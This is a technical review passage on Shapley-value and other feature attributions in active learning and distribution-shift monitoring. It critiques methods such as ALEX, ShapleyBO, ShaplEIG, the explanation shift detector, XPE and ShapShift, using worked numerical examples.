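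Each explanation showed the intercept and the five largest products of a feature's value and its coefficient, $\beta_ix_i$. These products are not Shapley values, and they compare every feature with zero. They use no reference data, so a change in the labelled set can affect them only through the model.

Explanations did not make the model learn faster. Over the 20 early queries, accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points for the group with profiles only, 11.7 for the group with predictions and 11.8 for the group with explanations. These differences were not significant. In the late stage, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in any group.

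Participants who had done well in a practice task labelled more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, while those who had done badly became more likely to accept the model's mistakes. Explanations also helped people adjust their trust. On a five-point scale, the group with explanations rated its trust in the early model at 2.42 and in the late model at 2.99. These findings are tentative because each group had 12 people and several of the effects were near the usual threshold of $p=0.05$.

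If weaker labellers tend to repeat the model's answers, an early mistake in the model's reasoning can enter the labels and persist through retraining. The attributions could then stabilise because the labels have come to agree with the model, and this would look like success on a measure of stability between rounds.

Ghai and colleagues also found that cases became harder to label as the model improved. In the group with profiles only, labels matched the census records 66.7% of the time in the early stage and 54.2% in the late stage. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even the best guess is right only half the time when the true probability is 0.5. Human guesses can also distort the model. If 60% of people with a certain profile have high incomes, a careful labeller who always gives the more likely answer will mark all of them as high. The relation between inputs and labels then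 looks sharper than it is, and the coefficients and attributions are too large. A labelled set from human annotators can therefore differ from the pool in $p(y\mid x)$ as well as in $p(x)$.

### Choosing examples by their explanations

Other researchers use attributions to choose which examples to label. *ALEX* (Mondal and Ganguly, 2020) does this with SHAP. In each round, the algorithm collects three times as many examples as it needs, choosing those with the least confident predictions. For each candidate, it computes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the candidate's explanation and those of the labelled examples. It then requests labels for the third of the candidates with the highest averages.

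For a linear model, we can work out what such a rule prefers if we replace the divergence with ordinary distance. The difference between two explanations is $\beta_i(x_i-x'_i)$ for each feature, so the reference data cancel out. The rule then looks for uncertain examples that are far from the labelled ones in the features with large coefficients. In the lending example, it would spread the labels along the boundary instead of clustering them around $(0.5,0.25)$. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence itself applies to probability distributions, and Mondal and Ganguly don't explain how they convert SHAP values, which can be negative.)

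The experiments tested ALEX on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes and shoes. Each experiment ran for ten rounds and started with one, five or ten labelled images per class. ALEX had the highest accuracy in four of the six settings and tied for the highest in a fifth. Starting from one MNIST image per class, it reached 60.6%, compared with 58.5% for the best alternative. In the remaining setting, Fashion-MNIST with five images per class, it reached 68.5%, below another method's 72.4%. The results have no error bars, so it is unclear whether leads of one or two points would hold with a different random seed.

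The evidence for better explanations is much weaker. After the last round, Mondal and Ganguly compared SHAP maps for a few images by eye. To recognise a zero, the ALEX model relied on the whole oval, while a model trained by ordinary uncertainty sampling relied mainly on its right side. They consider the ALEX map closer to human perception, but that doesn't make it a more accurate account of the model. Because they compared only the final models, their results don't show how either set of attributions changed over the ten rounds.

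Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, compare explanations with an expert's markings. They work with medical images on which a radiologist has outlined the relevant region, such as a tumour. Their attributions come from Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's gradients to highlight parts of an image, so they are not Shapley values. The acquisition function is

$$\lambda H(x)+(1-\lambda)D(x),$$

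where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $D$ is 0 if the highlighted area matches the outlined one and 1 if they don't overlap. The second term can select an image that the model classifies with confidence while relying on the wrong area. Entropy alone would pass over such an image.

The researchers started with 150 labelled images and added 60 in each of seven rounds. Accuracy on brain scans reached 77.2%, compared with 58.0% for random selection. It was 52.4% against 45.5% on one set of chest X-rays and 52.7% against 38.3% on another. These are large gains over five seeds, but random selection is a weak baseline. The researchers conclude that neither entropy nor misalignment is sufficient alone, but they only tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.9, so they tested neither one alone, and the gain could come mostly from entropy.

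To compute $D$, the method also needs an expert's outline for every image in the pool. Drawing an outline usually takes longer than naming a diagnosis, so the method saves effort only where outlines already exist. And Uddin and colleagues train the network to match the outlines as well as the labels, so the good alignment in their final examples doesn't come from the selection alone.

### Explaining why the algorithm wants a label

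An acquisition function takes an input and returns a number, so we can divide its output among the features just as we divide a prediction. *Why does this query need to be labeled?* (2025) uses this idea to let labellers influence the selection. The method breaks down the score of each unlabelled example into feature attributions $\phi_i$. Labellers then give each feature a weight $w_i$ based on what they know about it, and the algorithm ranks examples by the adjusted score

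$$\sum_iw_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

With Shapley values and all weights equal to 1, the adjusted score is the original score minus a constant, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose income contributes 0.3 and a faulty sensor reading contributes 0.4 to the score of application A. For application B, they contribute 0.5 and 0.1. Without adjustment, A ranks first, with 0.7 against 0.6. A labeller who knows about the fault can set the sensor's weight to 0, and B then ranks first, with 0.5 against 0.3. The paper reports that the method is effective when a dataset contains noisy features. But if the labeller wrongly dismisses a useful feature, the algorithm will avoid the examples that could reveal the mistake.

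Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, split the score further. Bayesian optimisation resembles active learning in that an algorithm chooses each new measurement using a model of the earlier ones. Its aim is to find the lowest point of a function that is expensive to measure, not to learn the function everywhere. A common acquisition function for input $x$ is

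$$c(x)=m(x)-\lambda s(x),$$

where $m$ is the predicted value, $s$ is its standard error and $\lambda$ sets how much the algorithm values exploration. The algorithm measures the point with the lowest $c$. By the linearity of Shapley values,

$$\phi_i(c)=\phi_i(m)-\lambda\,\phi_i(s),$$

so the method, ShapleyBO, can report for each feature how much it contributed because it promised a low value and how much because it was uncertain. If we drop $m$, the algorithm simply measures wherever its prediction is least certain, as some active learning methods do. The regression example shows what such an explanation looks like. Applied to the variance of 0.466 at $(1,-1)$, the Shapley formula gives 0.198 to feature 1 and 0.268 to feature 2. Both shares are far larger than at $(1,1)$, where the errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel.

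Rodemann and colleagues tracked these contributions over 60 noisy measurements of the function $x_1^2+2x_2^2+3x_3^2+4x_4^2$ and averaged them over 30 runs. With $\lambda=1$, the features with larger coefficients contributed more throughout, and the contributions hardly changed. With $\lambda=10$, uncertainty dominated at first and the four features contributed more equally. The predicted value became more important later, especially for the features with larger coefficients.

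These curves plot the Shapley attributions for a newly chosen point under a newly fitted model in each round, whereas the test described earlier kept the input fixed. The curves therefore show how each feature's contribution to the algorithm's choice of points changes from round to round. The attributions for any one input could change quite differently.

In a second experiment, simulated people worked with the algorithm to set the two controls of a soft robotic suit that supports the back during lifting. The simulations were built from the recorded preferences of 15 volunteers. The simulated person overruled the algorithm's proposal when the balance between the two controls' Shapley contributions differed too much from what they expected. For all 15 volunteers, this team found better settings than the algorithm alone, the simulated person alone and two teams with other rules for intervening.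 The advantage was statistically significant for ten. However, the simulated person had prior knowledge worth 90 measurements, while the algorithm started with three. When the researchers drastically reduced the simulated person's prior knowledge, every team did worse than the algorithm alone.

Watson and colleagues' entropy attributions could explain an entropy-based query in the same way. Their experiment added noise to one feature in the test data but not in the labelled set, so it doesn't show how such explanations change as labels accumulate.

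### Correcting an attribution

Many participants in Ghai and colleagues' study wanted to do more than supply labels. They left 81 comments asking for a feature to be weighted differently, such as less emphasis on marriage. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) introduces a way to act on such requests. An expert specifies what the attributions for an example should be, and the program uses them to create extra training data.

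Their version of SHAP uses a single reference row $b$. Let $y$ be the correct output for the example and $R_i$ the expert's attribution for feature $i$. The program replaces some set $U$ of features with their values in $b$ and labels the result

$$y-\sum_{i\in U}R_i.$$

Correcting attributions can distinguish between models that ordinary labels can't. In the example where two features always match, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ agree on all real data. Suppose an expert says that at $(1,1)$, compared with $(0,0)$, all the credit belongs to $x_1$. The program then adds the input $(0,1)$ with the label 0 and $(1,0)$ with the label 1. Of the three models, only $x_1$ fits both. These are the same kind of artificial input that a marginal calculation creates, so the correction determines the model's output where real data don't.

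The rule for SHAP assumes that a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, which is false when features interact. If the true model is $x_1x_2$, the correct Shapley attributions at $(1,1)$ are 0.5 each, so the program labels $(0,1)$ as 0.5 instead of 0. The second method uses Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. Occlusion gives feature 1 an attribution of 1, so the program labels $(0,1)$ correctly.

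The experiments fit this explanation. Corrections based on SHAP improved the models more than labels alone did, but Occlusion worked better than SHAP for logistic regression and for boosted trees predicting Boston house prices. Most experiments used a simulated expert that took the correct attributions from a known model. In one test on survival aboard the Titanic, Michiels and colleagues acted as the expert and encoded the rule "women and children first" as Occlusion attributions, and accuracy still improved. All the queries were random, so these results measure the value of corrections, not of active selection.

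A drifting reference would make an expert's corrections produce the wrong coefficients. For a linear model, a correction sets the coefficient to $R_i/(x_i-b_i)$. If an expert assigns $R_1=2$ to $x_1=1$ with the pool's average of 0 in mind as the reference, the coefficient should be 2. If the program instead takes $b_1=0.5$ from the labelled set, the coefficient becomes 4. Michiels and colleagues avoid this by taking $b$ from the average or median of the complete dataset.

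### Choosing coalitions instead of examples

A separate literature uses active selection to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli et al., 2026) treats the $2^d$ coalitions as the pool and calculating $v(S)$ as the labelling. It fits a Gaussian process to the coalition values known so far, then at each step evaluates the coalition that is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together. This expected reduction has an exact formula because Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values.

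In tests with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as established methods such as KernelSHAP at nearly all budgets, and usually more accurate. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain value often did worse than choosing at random, because calculating a very uncertain value can provide little information about the other coalitions' values or the Shapley values.

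The method is slow, because it normally refits the Gaussian process after every evaluation. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, speed it up by using the fact that Shapley values depend only on differences between complementary coalitions. With two features, for example,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The algorithm evaluates coalitions in such pairs, models only the differences and refits less often. Across 15 test problems, this reduced the time spent outside the evaluations by a factor of 233 to 1,634, with about the same average accuracy as ShaplEIG. The extra computation compared with simpler estimators was worthwhile when a single evaluation took about a tenth of a second or longer.

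Both methods reduce estimation error for a value function that the analyst has already chosen. In the lending example, the exact attribution of $x_1$ is 1 if the labelled set is the reference and 2 if the pool is. With the labelled set as the reference, a better estimator still converges to 1 rather than 2, but with fewer evaluations. Such an estimator could make the fixed-input test practical for a slow model, because each of the 40,000 explanations would need many fewer evaluations.

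## Can changes in attributions reveal and explain a shift?

A lender may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then it can't measure its model's accuracy on new applicants, but it can compute their attributions. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor and Google's Vertex AI track attributions over time to detect possible problems. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a statistical test for "explanation shift", a difference between the distributions of attributions on training data and on new data.

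### The explanation shift detector

The test applies one fixed model to old and new cases and checks whether a second model can tell their attributions apart:

1. Train the model $f$, and set aside some records from the same population as the training data.
2. Compute attributions for the records set aside, and label them 0.
3. Compute attributions for the new records, and label them 1.
4. Train a classifier, the detector, on half of these cases to predict the label from the attributions alone.
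5. Measure the detector's AUC on the other half.

The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen new case than to a randomly chosen old one. It is 0.5 if the detector does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. If the detector is a logistic regression, its weights show which features' attributions distinguish the new cases.

Mougan and colleagues tried this on US census data. They trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and compared that population with people in several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector's AUC was closest to its baseline for California in 2018, where only the year had changed, and highest for Puerto Rico, where it was 0.74 when both the model and the detector were linear. To find the features responsible, they refitted the detector on 1,000 resamples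 of each population and compared the weights. For Puerto Rico, the weight on place of birth differed most.

The same change of population affected other models differently. For a model that predicts whether someone's commute exceeds 20 minutes, Kansas stood out more than Puerto Rico. For a model of employment, citizenship was the main difference in Puerto Rico. These models use partly different columns, which explains some of the contrast. Even when two models use the same columns, the detector can give different answers for them, whereas a test on the inputs alone gives the same answer for both.

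### Do attributions detect more than inputs do?

Mougan and colleagues conclude that attributions are a more sensitive indicator than inputs or predictions. However, attributions can't contain more information about a shift than the inputs do. With the model and the reference data fixed, an exact calculation turns each input into one list of attributions. For any set $B$ of such lists, let $A$ be the set of inputs that produce them. The probability that the attributions fall in $B$ equals the probability that the input falls in $A$, both before and after the shift. Any difference between the attributions is therefore also a difference between the inputs. The prediction is the base value plus the sum of the attributions, so the same reasoning applies once more, and

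$$d_{\text{TV}}(\text{predictions})\le d_{\text{TV}}(\text{attributions})\le d_{\text{TV}}(\text{inputs}).$$

The best possible shift detector using the inputs is at least as good as the best possible one using the attributions. This holds even if the attributions contain random error, as long as the explainer treats old and new cases alike. If a detector using attributions does better in an experiment, the input detector must have been too simple or have had too few records.

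In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues used two standard normal features that were uncorrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. They trained boosted trees to predict $x_1x_2$ plus a little noise. They then compared 50,000 records from each population using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which checks whether two samples of a single variable come from the same distribution. The test detected no significant difference in either input ($p=0.33$ and $p=0.60$) but a highly significant difference in both attributions ($p<10^{-147}$).

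The attributions detect the shift here because each one combines the two features. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ with independent reference features that have mean 0, both attributions equal $x_1x_2/2$. Their average moves from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises to 0.2, while each feature's marginal distribution stays the same. A KS test on the product $x_1x_2$, or on the predictions, would have found the same shift without attributions.

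In a second experiment, the researchers added a third feature, set the target to $x_1x_2+x_3$, and gradually raised the correlation between the first two features. They scored each method by how closely its output followed the correlation. A logistic regression on the attributions scored 0.99, one on the predictions scored 0.96, and one on the inputs scored 0.18.

The input detector could not have detected the shift because it was a logistic regression, which ranks cases by a weighted sum of the features. For these normal features, any such sum is symmetric around 0 in both populations, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. A tree-based detector, or a logistic regression with an extra column for $x_1x_2$, could have found the shift in the inputs. The score is also higher for methods whose output rises steadily, so a detector that reached an AUC of 1 at the slightest correlation would have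 scored badly.

The advantage disappeared in a test on real census data. Mougan and colleagues trained the model on data from White people, without race as a feature, and then increased the share of a previously unseen group in the new data. The correlation with that share was 0.98 for the explanation detector's AUC, 0.99 for the KS test on the inputs, and 0.95 for a logistic regression on the inputs. The researchers describe the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 as statistically insignificant.

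For a linear model, the explanation detector is almost the same test as the input detector, because the marginal attribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ only shifts and rescales each feature. If no $\beta_i$ is 0, an unpenalized logistic regression has the same AUC on the attributions as on the inputs. Any gap between the two detectors then comes from details such as a penalty on large weights.

Attributions can still help when the data are limited and the model ignores most of the columns. Suppose a linear model uses one of 100 independent features, and the mean of that feature rises by half a standard deviation. An analyst trains a simple detector to tell old records from new ones, using 100 of each, and tests it on another 100 of each. The detector weights each column by the observed difference in means. Its AUC is about 0.64 on the attributions, where 99 columns are always 0, but only about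 0.55 on the inputs, where random differences in the other 99 columns obscure the real one. With a test set of this size, chance alone typically moves the AUC by 0.04, so only the attributions clearly reveal the shift.

Dropping irrelevant columns also prevents some false alarms. In another synthetic test, Mougan and colleagues raised the mean of a feature unrelated to the target. The shift was clear in the inputs but not in the attributions or predictions. This benefit is less certain with conditional attributions, which can give credit to unused features.

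No single AUC can serve as an alarm threshold, because the value depends on the model and the detector. For one new group, the AUC ranged from 0.520 to 0.625 across combinations of seven kinds of model and six kinds of detector. The shift was barely detectable with very simple models, such as decision trees with one or two levels of splits. An analyst therefore needs a baseline from the same model and detector, such as the AUC for two samples of old data.

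### When the reference data move too

The limit on information holds only if the old and new cases share a reference distribution. A mathematical example in *Explanation Shift* breaks this condition. The model is $f(x)=ax_1+bx_2$ plus a constant. Its two features are normally distributed with the same means and standard deviations in both datasets, but they are independent in the training data and have correlation $\rho$ in the new data. Mougan and colleagues show that the attribution of $x_1$ is $a(x_1-\mu_1)$ for the old cases but follows a different formula for the new ones. They take this as evidence that attributions reveal a change that tests of single features miss.

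The new formula appears because the conditional attributions for the new cases are computed under the new, correlated distribution. As an earlier example showed, a change in correlation is enough to change conditional attributions.

If the analyst keeps the training data as the reference, the attribution stays $a(x_1-\mu_1)$ for both old and new cases. Each attribution then has the same distribution before and after the shift, so testing the attributions one at a time reveals no more than testing the inputs one at a time.

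The experiments with tree models don't seem to depend on a reference that changes with new data. In an earlier version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) say they used path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose branch counts stay the same when new cases arrive.

A moving reference, where each population serves as its own reference, would make the detector almost useless. Suppose the model is $f(x)=x$ and a yes-or-no feature equals 1 for 50% of old applicants and 51% of new ones, a total variation distance of only 0.01. The old attributions are then −0.5 and 0.5, and the new ones are −0.51 and 0.49. No value occurs in both groups, so a flexible detector could reach an AUC of 1. The same would happen with two random samples from one population, because their means would usually differ slightly.

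### Missed failures and false alarms

Even with a fixed reference, the detector's result does not determine whether the model's accuracy has changed. Suppose the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ has independent standard normal features and is initially correct apart from noise. If the true relation then becomes $y=x_1+2x_2$ with the same noise, the average squared error rises by 2. The distribution of the inputs stays the same, so the distributions of the attributions and predictions do not change either, and the detector's AUC stays at 0.5. The distribution of outcomes is also unchanged, because the two coefficients have only been swapped.

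Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a change without new labels. With labels, they propose training a second model on the new outcomes and comparing its attributions with the first model's. In a synthetic test where the target changed from $x_1^2x_2$ to $x_1x_2^2$, the distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions stayed the same, but the attributions differed. Measuring the old model's error on the new labels is a simpler way to find out whether it still works, but the second model is more useful for finding out what has changed.

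Attributions can also fail in the opposite way, by changing when a shift does no harm. Suppose $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2. If the two features exchange ranges, the model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ is still exactly right, and its predictions have the same distribution as before. But the range of $x_1$'s attribution, measured from the old mean of 0.5, moves from $[-0.5, 0.5]$ to $[0.5, 1.5]$. The detector's AUC is therefore 1, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

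Mougan and colleagues tested this example and report that the predictions looked the same but the attributions differed. That result fits a linear model, but they describe the models in their synthetic tests as boosted trees. Trees trained on the old data would have all their splits inside the old ranges. Every new case would then follow the same path through every tree and receive the same prediction, so the distribution of predictions would have had to change. For such a model the alarm would be justified. An explanation shift is best treated as a reason to label some new cases, since it can't by itself distinguish a model that still works after the change from one that fails.

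### Parts of the shift as players

A detector's weights suggest which attributions have changed, but they don't measure how much each change contributed to a loss of accuracy or a rise in approvals. Three methods use the Shapley formula to measure this. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides up a change in performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) does the same when the new data have no labels. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides up a change in the average prediction.

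| | Players | Amount divided | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Causal mechanisms | Change in average loss | Needed |
| Decker and colleagues | Shifts in single features | Estimated change in loss | Not needed |
| Bewley and colleagues | Proportions of subgroups | Change in average prediction | Not needed |

All three methods explain the shift but do not change the explanations of individual predictions. None of them prevents a new reference file or a retrained model from changing the reasons a lender gives an applicant.

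### Which mechanism caused the loss of accuracy?

A causal mechanism, in Zhang and colleagues' sense, is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. If $x$ causes $y$, the mechanisms are $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. The value of a coalition $S$ is the change in the model's average loss $\ell$ when only the mechanisms in $S$ take their new form:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{D_S}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{D_{\text{old}}}[\ell],$$

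where $D_S$ combines the new mechanisms in $S$ with the old versions of the rest.

Suppose $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the true relation is $y=2x$ plus noise, and the model is $f(x)=2x$. Then the mean of $x$ rises to 1 and the true slope falls to 1. If only the mean changes, the model is still right and the mean squared error doesn't rise. If only the slope changes, the error rises by 1, and if both change, it rises by 2. Averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders attributes 0.5 of the increase to the shift in $x$ and 1.5 to the change in slope. The shift in $x$ gets a share because it increases the error caused by the change in slope.

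Nobody observes a population in which only one mechanism has changed, so the method reweights old records to simulate such a population. Each mechanism's weight is the ratio of its new density to its old density. The method estimates this ratio with classifiers trained to distinguish old records from new ones, and multiplies the weights of all the mechanisms in the coalition.

The assumptions are demanding. The analyst must know the causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which, and must observe every variable in it. The mechanisms must be able to change independently, and the old data must cover every combination of values that can occur in the new data. Estimating a change in $p(y\mid x)$ also requires new labels. The analyst can't infer the graph from the data alone. Zhang and colleagues compare two cases. In one, $x$ causes $y$ and the mean of $x$ has changed. In the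 other, $y$ causes $x$ and the mean of $y$ has changed. The model's loss rises by the same amount in both cases, but the correct attribution differs.

In their main case study, the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care. They removed some older patients from the data of four hospitals in the Midwestern United States to create a known shift. They then trained a model on the remaining data and applied it to four hospitals in the South, with only 250 southern records available. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (29.5%) to age. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8% and reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the merged data or on the southern records alone.

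The result confirms that the method can find a shift that the researchers planted, and that acting on it helped. It is weaker evidence that the amounts assigned to the other mechanisms are accurate, because nobody knows their true contributions. The researchers also report some variance in the estimated weights, which is a particular concern with 250 new records.

In a second case study, on microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between images and tumour labels. This agrees with earlier evidence that adapting a model to unlabelled images from a new hospital helps. But the new hospital's images may look so different that few of the old images resemble them, which makes the weights unreliable.

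### Estimating the harm without new labels

Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), the method of Decker and colleagues, avoids the causal graph by pairing each new case with an old one. It uses optimal transport, which matches two samples so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The old partner $\tilde x$ stands for what the new case $x$ would have looked like before the shift, and its known label $\tilde y$ stands in for the missing one. The value function is the loss when only the features in $S$ have shifted:

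$$v(S)=\ell\bigl(f(x_S,\tilde x_{\bar S}),\,\tilde y\bigr).$$

For example, the model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ has a squared loss of 0 on a pre-shift case $(1,1)$ with label 3, and a loss of $(6-3)^2=9$ on its matched post-shift case $(3,0)$ with the same label. If only $x_1$ had shifted, the loss would be 16, and if only $x_2$ had, it would be 1. The Shapley attributions for the increase in loss are 12 for feature 1 and −3 for feature 2, because the fall in $x_2$ partly corrects the error that the rise in $x_1$ causes. Ordinary SHAP values for the new case, with reference means of 0, would be 6 and 0, which do not measure the increase in loss.

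XPE assumes that the shift changes the inputs but hardly changes the labels, as when dirt on a camera lens spoils a picture of a digit. The label distribution of each old case may differ from that of its shifted version by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the estimated performance is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. If the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs stay the same, XPE can pair each case with an identical old one and estimate no drop in performance. The explanation shift detector also misses this kind of change.

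A variant called XPPE replaces the loss with the entropy of the prediction, so it doesn't even need the old labels. Like the entropy attributions of Watson and colleagues, it can't flag a prediction that is confident and wrong.

Decker and colleagues simulated eight kinds of damage, such as fog, spatter and changes in brightness, on four image datasets. Since they had created the damage, they could undo it in chosen parts of an image and measure how much performance recovered. The correlation between XPE's attributions and that recovery ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. They also tested a simple form of attribution monitoring, which takes the absolute difference between the SHAP values of a new image and those of the old image paired with it. Its correlation with the recovery was never above 0.32 and usually below 0.1.

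This is direct evidence that a feature's attribution can change a lot without that feature causing much harm. However, the comparison favours XPE, because the test measures changes in loss, while the SHAP values explain the prediction. The simulated damage also suits the assumption about labels, because the label borrowed from the old partner was correct in more than 85% of cases for every kind of damage. Borrowed labels may be correct less often in real shifts.

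A test on speech was closer to a change of population. The researchers trained a network to recognise spoken digits using only male voices, then applied it to groups with no women, half women and only women. As the proportion of women rose, XPE and XPPE placed a larger share of attribution on the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices, but the methods based on ordinary SHAP values did not. An engineer could use this increase to trace poor performance to the selection of the training data, even if nobody had recorded the speakers' sex.

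### Why did the average prediction change?

A bank may want to know why its model now approves more people, whether or not the approvals are right. ShapShift explains such a change without labels. Its players are conditional probabilities of subgroups, such as the share of applicants with a job, or the share of employed applicants with a high income. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the probabilities in $S$ take their new values and the others keep their old ones.

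Suppose a decision tree predicts an approval probability of 0.2 for people without a job, 0.5 for employed people with a low income and 0.9 for employed people with a high income. The share of applicants with a job rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants with a high income rises from 50% to 75%. The average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.68. It would be 0.60 if only employment had changed and 0.56 if only income had. The attributions are therefore 0.11 for employment and 0.07 for income, which add up to the rise of 0.18.

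Bewley and colleagues use conditional proportions because an analyst can change one without changing the others. If the players were the shares of the three groups, changing one would force the others to adjust to keep the total at 100%, and the attributions would depend on how they adjusted.

For a single tree, the changes at its splits explain the whole change in the average. For a forest or a neural network they don't, because the average prediction within a leaf can change too. ShapShift adds one more player, which switches all the leaf averages from old to new, and reports its attribution as the unexplained part:

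$$\text{percent unexplained}=100\times\frac{|\phi_{\text{leaf averages}}|}{|\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}|}.$$

For a forest, the method analyses every tree and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a surrogate tree, choosing splits to keep the network's average prediction in each leaf similar before and after the shift. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary surrogate tree with ten leaves left 73% of the change unexplained, while a tree grown this way left 8.1%.

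The largest test covered 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged below 6% for forests, boosted trees and neural networks, with only seven proportions in each explanation. However, Bewley and colleagues trained each model on data from both populations, so these tests don't show how the method performs when a model is applied to a population absent from its training data.

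A low unexplained percentage can also hide large changes. If half the people are in a leaf whose average prediction rises by 0.1 and half are in a leaf whose average falls by 0.1, the two changes cancel and nothing appears unexplained. Choosing the best of many trees makes such chance cancellation more likely. The researchers found that the unexplained part tended to shrink as forests grew. They consider this promising, but some of the improvement could come from cancellation.

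The surrogate tree for a neural network may also split on a feature that the network doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does use. ShapShift can explain only a change in the average prediction. When the two features in the earlier example exchange ranges, the average prediction of $x_1+x_2$ stays at 2, so the method has no change to divide even though every attribution has moved.
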